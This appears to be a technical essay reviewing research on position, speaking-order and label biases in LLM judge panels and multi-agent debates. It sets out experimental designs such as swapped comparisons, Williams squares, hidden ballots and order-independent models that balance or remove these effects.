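For GPT-OSS 120B on one benchmark, reading the self-assessments raised the share of individual votes that were exactly right from 20% to 36%. The group's verdict did not become more accurate, because the agents voted unanimously three times as often. Combining votes corrects errors only if agents make different ones, and these agents had started to make the same ones, so their increased agreement was not a sign of a more reliable verdict.

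Requiring agents to agree can also do direct harm. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to judge AI debates about science and technology. The prompt gave each copy a true or false belief about the general topic, and the panel was always split two to one. After reading a debate, the copies in some panels voted separately, while those in others discussed the question until they agreed.

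When panels had to agree, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Panels whose judges voted separately ended at 53.8%. Most of the loss came from panels in which two of the three judges had started with the true belief. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, so requiring agreement led to some wrong verdicts where a simple vote would have been right.

Being outnumbered made judges change their answers. When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 5.1% in the majority. Without that requirement, the figures were 25.1% and 8.2%. Carro and colleagues randomly assigned the beliefs to positions in the speaking order, so a consistent advantage for one position can't explain the difference.

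Discussion raised the scores of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panels mixed five models and gave the judges different personas. Scores fell slightly for panels of seven copies of one model. Different models probably make fewer of the same mistakes, so another judge's answer adds more new information.

### Do panels of reviewers amplify position bias?

Some systems have a second model review a judge's verdict. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes the verdict more or less dependent on the order of the answers. A judge scored two answers to the same prompt, then went through three rounds in which a critic challenged the scores and the judge reconsidered them. The researchers repeated the process with the two answers swapped and counted how often the judge's verdict stayed the same.

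| Judge | Critic | Same verdict before debate | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4% | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.2% | 59.4% | 61.7% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |

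These figures are for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Consistency fell after the first round in all nine pairings of judge and critic, and further rounds did little to restore it. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies position bias and the three other biases they tested.

The drop could instead come from general instability. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, and each swap started a new debate that could go a different way. Debate also made verdicts less consistent under changes unrelated to order. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked to reason through the task before judging, its verdict stayed the same 88.3% of the time without debate and 75.8% after one round. That drop is slightly larger than the one for swapped answers. Rerunning each debate unchanged would show how much of the lost consistency is specific to order.

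An unreliable verdict harms anyone who depends on it, whatever the cause. But the choice of critic can affect consistency. When Ma and colleagues used a critic whose internal workings they had altered to ignore order, GPT-4o mini's consistency rose to 83.1% after three rounds.

Having a final judge read several models' separate verdicts before reaching its own worked better than having models debate a verdict. With GPT-4o mini as the final judge and verdicts from four models, consistency rose from 79.3% to 81.9% on MT-Bench and from 79.3% to 85.4% on a second set of questions. With only two verdicts, results were often worse than with a single judge. The models reached their verdicts without seeing one another's, so their errors were more likely to cancel out.

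### A manager that can send work back

Review also creates a difference in authority when one agent can reject another's work. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested this on business reports about 43 gaming laptops. Two teams each wrote a report on every laptop. Both had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. The manager could only comment in the flat team, but could order up to two revisions in the hierarchical team.

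The researchers assigned five frontier models to the roles at random and used the same assignment for both teams. The manager's model was therefore no more likely than the others to be the most capable on the team, and its authority came only from its title and prompt.

Five judge models rated the flat teams' reports as more useful than the hierarchical teams' reports (4.72 against 4.62 out of 5) and slightly clearer. The reports were equally long, but those from hierarchical teams had 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", and took 51.5% more tokens to produce.

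The difference in hedging arose during revision. The hierarchical team's first draft hedged no more than the flat team's report on the same laptop. When the manager sent a draft back, the writer typically kept 88% of the text and added qualifications, which Agachan and colleagues read as compliance without reconsideration. The manager had little to correct, since 85 of the 86 reports stated every listed technical specification correctly.

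Each additional revision was associated with a clarity score 0.14 points lower, but the manager chose which drafts to send back and may have chosen the weaker ones. In the 11 runs where the manager ordered no revisions, the hierarchical team's reports scored slightly higher than the flat team's, though chance could explain that. The two managers also differed in what they read as well as in authority, since the hierarchical team's manager read all the work so far and the flat team's manager read only the latest piece.

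It is unclear whether people would notice the difference. Two human raters compared the reports on 20 laptops without knowing which team had written them. They preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 cases, but one rater preferred it in 14 of 20 and the other in seven of 19. The study is stronger evidence that orders to revise make models hedge than that hierarchy makes reports noticeably worse.

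### When reviewers read the first review

In peer review and code review, a later reviewer may read an earlier verdict before giving its own. Suppose two reviewers would each catch a certain bug 70% of the time, and either can block the code. If they work independently, both miss the bug 9% of the time. If the second reviewer copies the first one's verdict half the time, the bug gets through in 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 19.5% of cases. If it always copies, the bug gets through in 30%. In each case where the bug gets through, the record shows two approvals, whether or not the second reviewer copied the first.

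*Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (2025) measured a related effect in academic peer review. GPT-4o read the reviews of 50 papers and wrote a meta-review for each, which summarizes the reviews and recommends a decision. A statistical model estimated how much weight each reviewer's recommendation had in the decision. The first review had a weight of 0.255 in GPT-4o's decisions, compared with 0.193 in those of human committees.

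This suggests that GPT-4o relied more on the first review than people did. But the estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 50 papers, and the comparison with people doesn't show what would happen if the same review came last. The agent was also summarizing finished reviews, so the result doesn't show whether reading the first review would change what a second reviewer writes. Testing that would require showing the first review to some reviewers and not to others.

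### Credit for the wrong agent or model

Many developers rank models by having a judge compare the models' answers, so a judge's position bias can distort the ranking. Suppose two models are equally good and a judge picks the answer printed second 60% of the time. If the software always prints Model B's answer second, B wins by about 60 to 40 over 100 questions. Adding questions reduces random error but not this bias, so over 1,000 questions B wins by about 600 to 400 and the false difference looks more certain.

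The choice of judge can change both the size of such an error and whom it benefits. In *BayesJudge* (2026), three models compared pairs of summaries in both orders. The table covers only the pairs on which a judge's two verdicts conflicted, excluding ties.

| Judge | Pairs with conflicting verdicts | Chose the second summary both times | Chose the first both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 |
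| GPT-4o mini | 329 | 273 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 would have given a large unearned advantage to a system whose summaries were always shown second, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have given it a small one. Two developers could rank the same systems differently because they used different judges.

Speaking order can also distort how credit is assigned within a team. In the debates of Xu and colleagues, the stronger agent lost influence when it spoke last, so a developer who removed the least influential agent from a team might remove a capable one.

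Blame can spread in the same way. In *POIROT*, members of a trading-advice team often suspected the agent called the Fundamentals Analyst. After reading their peers' suspicions, agents would vote for that analyst as well as the real culprit. The analyst then had as much support as the culprit, and the committee blamed the analyst instead. Accuracy collapsed except when the Fundamentals Analyst or the Market Analyst, another frequent suspect, had caused the fault.

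## Designs that balance or remove the effects

A developer can balance an artifact over many runs by giving each agent the favored label or speaking position equally often. The developer can also remove the artifact, so that it has no effect even within a single run.

If a judge leans toward the answer it reads last, randomizing the order favors neither side over 1,000 cases, but the order may still decide a single close case. Yin and colleagues likewise object that random orders only randomize who benefits from the bias. Balancing is enough for ranking two models over thousands of comparisons, but it does little for a person whose only application the agents rejected.

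### Swapping two sides

With two sides, the simplest design is to run the comparison in both orders and accept a winner only if the same side wins both times. A changed verdict counts as a tie. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) describes combining the verdicts from both positions as the usual remedy, and notes that position bias occurs mostly in close pairs. Most ties should therefore occur when the two sides are hard to separate.

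As in the invariance test, verdicts must be recorded by answer rather than by slot, so *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) converts each "first" or "second" into the answer it refers to. The baseline again comes from repeating prompts unchanged. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) gave two judges 80 prompts, ten times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict all ten times on 92.5% of the prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 76% to 82%. About 3% of Claude's verdicts and 6% to 8% of Gemini's changed between repeats, so if swapping the answers changed 7% of Gemini's verdicts, that would not be evidence of an order effect.

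Shuffling the options sometimes changes a model's answers much more often than repeating the same question does. In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Mercury Decide, a commercial model that chooses among listed options. One shuffle changed 7.6% of its answers, while asking the identical question again changed 0.7%. For this comparison, the model must generate a new answer for each repeat. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which ran 21 judges in both orders, turned off response caching so that the software couldn't return a stored reply.

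If the position bias is strong, swapping the order almost always produces a tie. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a model that values option *a* at 5 and option *b* at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever it reads first. The model picks whichever option comes first, so the swap ends in a tie even though it slightly prefers *b*. With random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction, the model picks *b* 87.5% of the time when *b* comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. That averages 62.5% over both orders, so enough repetitions will reveal the preference.

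Raising the temperature adds this noise. In Yin and colleagues' paint-color comparisons, the models chose by position at least 98% of the time at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, with 50 repetitions of each order, eight of the 12 combinations of model and quality level showed a significant preference for one color. This method requires many samples for one decision, and a slight preference may still be wrong.

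Swapping the print order of two finished messages takes one extra judgment, but changing who speaks first requires a whole extra debate because the agents have to write everything again.

### Orders for three or four agents

For three agents, running all six speaking orders balances everything about the order. *Ptolemy* (2026) used all six orders in a study of people using three versions of a data tool. Two of the 12 participants got each order, so each version came first, second and third four times.

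Four agents have 24 orders, which is often too many. A Latin square, in which each agent takes each place once, needs only four:

| Run | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

This square, known as a Williams design, also has each agent speak directly after every other agent exactly once. B, for example, follows A in run 1, D in run 3 and C in run 4. Run 3 is run 1 backwards, and run 4 is run 2 backwards, so each agent speaks before any other in exactly two of the four runs.

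Plain rotation (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) gives each agent each place, but it keeps the agents in the same circular order. B speaks directly after A in three of the four runs, and A never speaks directly after B. If B tends to defer to whoever has just spoken, rotation will make A look influential. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes designs that reduce the variation caused by order without using more resources than rotation. It also warns that an audit will miss the same effects as the design it is based on. For example, comparing the four rotations can't show what would have happened if A had spoken directly after B.

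Teng and colleagues found a related weakness when they averaged a model's answers over every rotation of a list of options. Shuffling the list before rotating it still changed 2.3% of the answers from Gemma 4 12B and 3.0% of those from Qwen3-8B, compared with 7.1% and 7.4% without averaging. Rotating ABCD and rotating ACBD produce different sets of orders, so the averaged answers can differ.

The Williams square does not balance the full debate history that each agent reads before speaking. A speaks second only after D, and third only after B and C. If B and C are copies of one model, A faces a ready-made majority when it speaks third, but it never speaks third after B and D. Balancing the whole history would require all 24 orders.

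| Number of agents | Runs for rotation | Runs for a Williams design | Runs for every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 120 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 3,628,800 |

Repeating each order multiplies the number of runs. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) presented ten types of therapy to each of 16 models in the ten orders of a Williams design, and ran each order three times. With 15 case descriptions, this took 450 runs per model and 7,200 in all. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) makes voting over reordered prompts more efficient by processing them in batches.

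### Shuffling labels separately

Labels need to be shuffled separately from speaking order. If the program calls whoever speaks first "Agent 1", the Latin square balances labels and turns together, so their effects can't be separated. If agent A is always "Agent 1", the square varies the turns but not the labels.

In experiments with answer options, Teng and colleagues changed only the options' letters, then only their places in the list, then both, and counted how many answers changed.

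| What changed | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Letters only | 9.1% | 14.0% |
| Places only | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| Both | 11.9% | 20.0% |

Changing the letters and moving the places each had an effect, but doing both had no more effect than moving the places alone. A developer who only shuffled both together could not have known that the letters mattered.

*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) uses a small design to separate the effect of question order from that of answer labels. It asks pairs of questions in both orders and runs two versions of each order, one in which the letter A stands for the first possible answer and one in which it stands for the second. It then weights the two versions equally in the result.

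For four agents, the equivalent design combines the four speaking orders with four sets of labels. In the first set, A to D are Agents 1 to 4. In the second, they are Agents 2, 3, 4 and 1, and so on. The 16 combinations give every agent every label in every speaking position exactly once. Instead of running all 16 on every question, the program can run each question once in each of the four speaking orders and shift the labels by one from each question to the next. Every four questions then cover all 16 combinations.

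Messages appear in the order the agents spoke unless the program shuffles the finished messages before displaying them, which requires each message to make sense by itself.

### Position as a factor in the analysis

Once the runs are balanced, the analysis can treat place as a possible cause alongside the agent's identity. This invented table covers questions on which the agents disagreed when they answered alone. Each cell shows how often the group ended up with the answer the agent had given alone.

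| Agent | Spoke first | Second | Third | Last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 58% | 56% | 60% | 61% |
| B | 72% | 60% | 58% | 62% | 63% |
| C | 68% | 56% | 54% | 58% | 59% |
| D | 82% | 70% | 68% | 72% | 73% |
| Average | 73% | 61% | 59% | 63% | 64% |

Every cell is the sum of the overall average, an amount for the agent and an amount for its place in the speaking order. For D speaking first, that is 64 + 9 + 9 = 82. If the developer had only run the order DBCA, D would have scored 82% and the others 58% on average. Speaking first would have accounted for half of that 24-point lead.

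Real results won't fit so neatly. A researcher would normally fit the same sum to the logarithm of the odds, adding terms for label, display position and each question, since some questions are harder than others. Four runs of one question are not independent, so the margin of error should depend mainly on the number of questions.

The effects of speaking position can cancel out in an average, so the researcher should also report how many questions got a different final answer when the order changed, alongside how many did when the run was repeated without changes.

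### First answers in private

Making the first round simultaneous is the most direct way to stop the first speaker from shaping everyone's first answer. Kaesberg and colleagues tested this with groups of three Llama 3 8B agents on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require multi-step reasoning. In their ordinary debates, the agents often just polished the first agent's answer. When every agent had to write its own draft first, accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 points.

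A stricter version, in which the agents never conversed and saw only the solutions from the previous turn, gained 7.4 points. The final answers also became less alike, which fits the idea that the agents had been copying. But the test used a small, old model and one benchmark, and separate drafts give the group more attempts at the question as well as removing the opening turn.

Hiding more information from agents doesn't always help. When Kaesberg and colleagues let agents share their reasoning but not their final solutions, accuracy fell by 6.4 points and the answers became more alike.

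Collecting private first answers doesn't change the agents' labels or display positions, and if the agents then take turns, speaking order matters again from the second round. It is also a poor fit for tasks that agents should divide up, such as planning. For a question with one right answer, the saved answers also show what each agent answered on its own, which is needed to calculate influence share.

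### Hidden ballots

In a hidden ballot, each agent votes without seeing the other votes, and ordinary code counts the results. Secrecy partly protects human voters from pressure or revenge. Agents have less need of that protection, but hiding earlier votes also stops later voters from copying them.

Holding a private ballot before any discussion keeps the votes independent and preserves the gain in accuracy that copying would destroy. If the ballot comes after discussion, it prevents only the copying that would have happened during the vote itself, so three agents who have already adopted Agent 1's mistake will still vote for it.

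Kaesberg and colleagues compared ways of counting votes but didn't compare open votes with secret ones, so the case for hidden ballots rests on reasoning rather than a direct test. They did find that agents allowed to approve any number of answers often approved all of them, and 59% of these discussions ended without a decision. Giving each agent a single vote avoids this. The drawback of a hidden ballot is that agents can't react to one another's votes, for instance by raising one last objection when everyone else is about to approve faulty code.

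### Masked and reshuffled labels

Masking labels greatly reduced deference in Choi, Zhu and Li's experiments but left accuracy about the same. Masking doesn't address the effects of speaking turn or display position, and it removes useful information when a label reflects real expertise.

A program can also shuffle the messages separately for each reader. Suppose three judges have no real preference among three answers, and each picks the one it reads last. If they all read the answers in the same order, they choose the same answer and the verdict looks unanimous. If each gets a separate random order, they all agree in only one case in nine. The developer can see from the disagreement that the panel had no real preference.

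This balances the effects within a single run. Each judge is as biased as before, but the biases no longer all point the same way. Nobody seems to have measured the benefit in a debate. The benefit should be larger with more judges, since with only one, chance decides which way the bias points.

Fresh labels make it harder for agents to refer to one another. If one agent writes "Review 2 is wrong about the loop", Review 2 may be a different text for the next reader. To avoid this, agents can quote the claim they dispute, or the program can translate the labels for each reader. Even then, readers can't follow one speaker across the discussion and notice, for example, that it keeps changing its story.

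### Models that read messages as a set

All these designs leave the model itself sensitive to order. Some researchers have changed the model so that it reads several texts as an unordered set.

A language model gets the order of its input from two sources. Position encoding numbers each token by its place in the text, and the causal mask lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) changes both with a method called Set-Based Prompting. It starts the numbering at the same point for every text in a set and stops the texts from drawing on one another. Text after the set can still draw on all of them. The model combines what it draws on in a weighted sum, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the output is provably the same for every order of the texts.

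Set-Based Prompting needs no training and slightly less computation than usual. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried all 24 orders of the options in MMLU's exam questions. For Llama 2 models, the method did at least as well as a typical order, but for Llama 3 it only matched the worst order.

Later tests gave worse results. In *RoToR*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found that Set-Based Prompting cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU from 68.3% to 31.1%. When they put the answer to a question in one of several passages, the unmodified model found it 50% to 56% of the time, whatever the number of passages. With Set-Based Prompting, the model found it 42.5% of the time with ten passages and 14.1% with 30. Models have never seen text laid out this way in training, which probably explains much of the loss. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) report that further training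 on such inputs significantly improves accuracy.

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents PINE, a method that lets a model draw on all the other texts in a list as it processes each one. PINE treats the text being processed as the last in the list and arranges the others by their relevance to it, so the original order has no effect. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses, Llama 3 70B scored 78.9% with the responses in random order and 87.6% with PINE, while Llama 3 8B scored 65.3% and 73.4%.

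These gains may be overstated. A model that sees the responses in random order should score about halfway between its scores when the better response is always first and when it is always second. The 70B model scored 87.8% and 80.3% in those two arrangements, so it should have scored about 84% with random order, but it scored below 80.3%. Compared with the halfway point, PINE gained 3.6 points with the 70B model and almost nothing with the 8B model. Wang and colleagues also compared PINE with averaging over both orders, which scored 69.0% on the 8B model.

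PINE took about twice as long as usual with two responses and eight times as long with 20 documents, though its code was not optimized. Its guarantee that order won't affect the output can also fail. Yoon and colleagues found that with 30 passages, rounding left 42% of them with tied relevance scores, and ties let the original order affect the output. Their method, RoToR, uses one fixed order, such as alphabetical, for all the texts. It took 43% less time than PINE on 30 passages and found the hidden answer more often with Llama 3.1 8B. On MMLU, RoToR scored 62.8% averaged over different orders, compared with 65.5% for the unmodified model.

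Alphabetical order is consistent but still arbitrary. When Teng and colleagues sorted answer options from Z to A instead of A to Z, 7.2% of one model's answers changed, as did 8.5% of the other's. If a debate sorted its messages alphabetically, an agent could gain an advantage from the first word of its message.

Other methods depend on further training:

- Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, build order-free reading into the model. One run replaces the k! runs needed to vote over every order of k options.
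- Teng and colleagues' Prism-1 reads each option separately and scores it without reference to the others. It was right 79.5% of the time with Gemma 4 12B and 78.0% with Qwen3-8B. The same models, trained on the same data but reading a normal list, scored 80.4% and 77.9%. Counting only questions that they got right both before and after a shuffle, they scored 77.8% and 74.3%.
- *One Bias After Another* (2026) removes signals about position from inside reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. This reduced position bias without eliminating it.

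Training a model on shuffled lists is not enough to remove the order effect either. In Teng and colleagues' tests, one shuffle still changed about 6% of answers after three passes through the training data.

None of these experiments tested a modified model in a debate, where order sometimes carries meaning because a rebuttal makes sense only after the claim it answers. The methods that keep texts apart also prevent a model from checking one message against another as it reads them. Prism-1 rules out comparison altogether, so it suits choices in which each option can be judged on its own.

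Numbered labels are another obstacle. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that numbering the options reintroduces order and voids the guarantee, and Egressy and Stühmer removed the numbers for the same reason. An order-free agent that reads "Agent 1" and "Agent 2" may still favor Agent 1. Such an agent may also follow a message that merely asserts authority. When Teng and colleagues added an option stating that a particular wrong answer was correct, Set-Based Prompting switched to that answer on 55% of questions with one model and 31% with the other. Prism-1 never switched, because no option could affect another's score.

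All of this requires access to the model's internals, so a developer who rents a closed model can't use it.

### What each design handles

| Design | Label | Speaking turn | Display position | What it costs or discards | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two finished messages | Balances it if the tags swap too | Leaves it | Balances it | A second judgment; close cases become ties | Measured on judges |
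| Williams design for speaking order | Leaves it without a separate shuffle | Balances it | Balances it, but tied to turn | Four debates for four agents | Balance follows from the design |
| Private first answers | Leaves it | Removes it from the first round | Leaves it | Building on earlier work | Accuracy up 3.3 points on one benchmark |
| Hidden ballot | Leaves it | Removes it from the vote | Leaves it | Last-minute objections | Reasoned only |
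| Masked labels | Removes it, unless style or layout reveals the author | Leaves it | Leaves it | Knowledge of who is expert | Less deference, similar accuracy |
| Fresh shuffle for each reader | Spreads it across readers | Leaves it | Spreads it across readers | Following one speaker | Reasoned only |
| Order-free model | Leaves it | Leaves it | Removes it | Meaningful order, and in some methods comparison | Measured outside debates |

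Two remedies from earlier experiments use the effects instead of balancing or removing them, so they don't belong in the table. Xu and colleagues lowered the agreeableness of a strong agent that spoke late, and MADC puts the most popular answer last.

### A protocol for four reviewers

Suppose four agents, A to D, review changes to a program and vote to approve or block each one. The developer decides in advance that a change passes only if at least three agents approve. A two-two split therefore blocks the change, and the order of the agents in a list never breaks a tie.

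1. **First reviews.** Each agent reads the change alone and writes a verdict with its reasons. The program saves all four.
2. **Masking.** The program removes names, model names and titles, and keeps evidence such as line numbers and failed tests. Every review gets the same plain heading.
3. **Reading.** Each agent starts with a fresh context, so that nothing marks its own review as its own, and reads all four reviews. The program gives each reader a different row of the Williams square, chosen at random. Because there are four readers and four reviews, each review appears once in each place within a single panel.
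4. **Revision.** The agents write new reviews in parallel and name the evidence behind any change of verdict.
5. **Ballot.** Each agent casts one private vote, without seeing the revised reviews, and ordinary code counts them.

In one invented case, A, B and D first approve a change, and C votes against it because the program crashes on an empty list. After reading C's review, A and D trace the code, find the same crash and switch their votes. The record keeps both the first vote, three to one for the change, and the final vote, three to one against, so that readers don't mistake the final votes for three independent discoveries of the bug.

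This design removes speaking turns and most labels, and balances display positions across the readers. A developer can test for the remaining effects on 48 changes, 24 known to be sound and 24 known to be faulty. For each change, the program keeps the first reviews fixed and runs the later steps four times, moving every reader to a new row of the square each time. It then repeats one of those runs exactly. The test takes 192 first reviews and 240 panels of eight replies each, or 2,112 replies in total.

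The report should give the results before and after the agents read one another, with the effect of order beside the effect of mere repetition. These figures are invented:

| Result | First votes | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes approved | 5 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Sound changes blocked | 2 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| Verdicts that changed in an exact repeat | – | 2 of 48 |
| Verdicts that changed with a new reading order | – | 3 of 48 on average |

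A difference of one changed verdict in 48 is too small to show that reading order still matters, though it doesn't rule out a small effect. The first two rows are more useful to the developer because they show that the panel made seven mistakes before the agents read one another's reviews and seven afterwards. Discussion made the panel stricter but no more accurate. If letting a bug through is no worse than blocking good code, the developer could stop after the first votes and save most of the cost.
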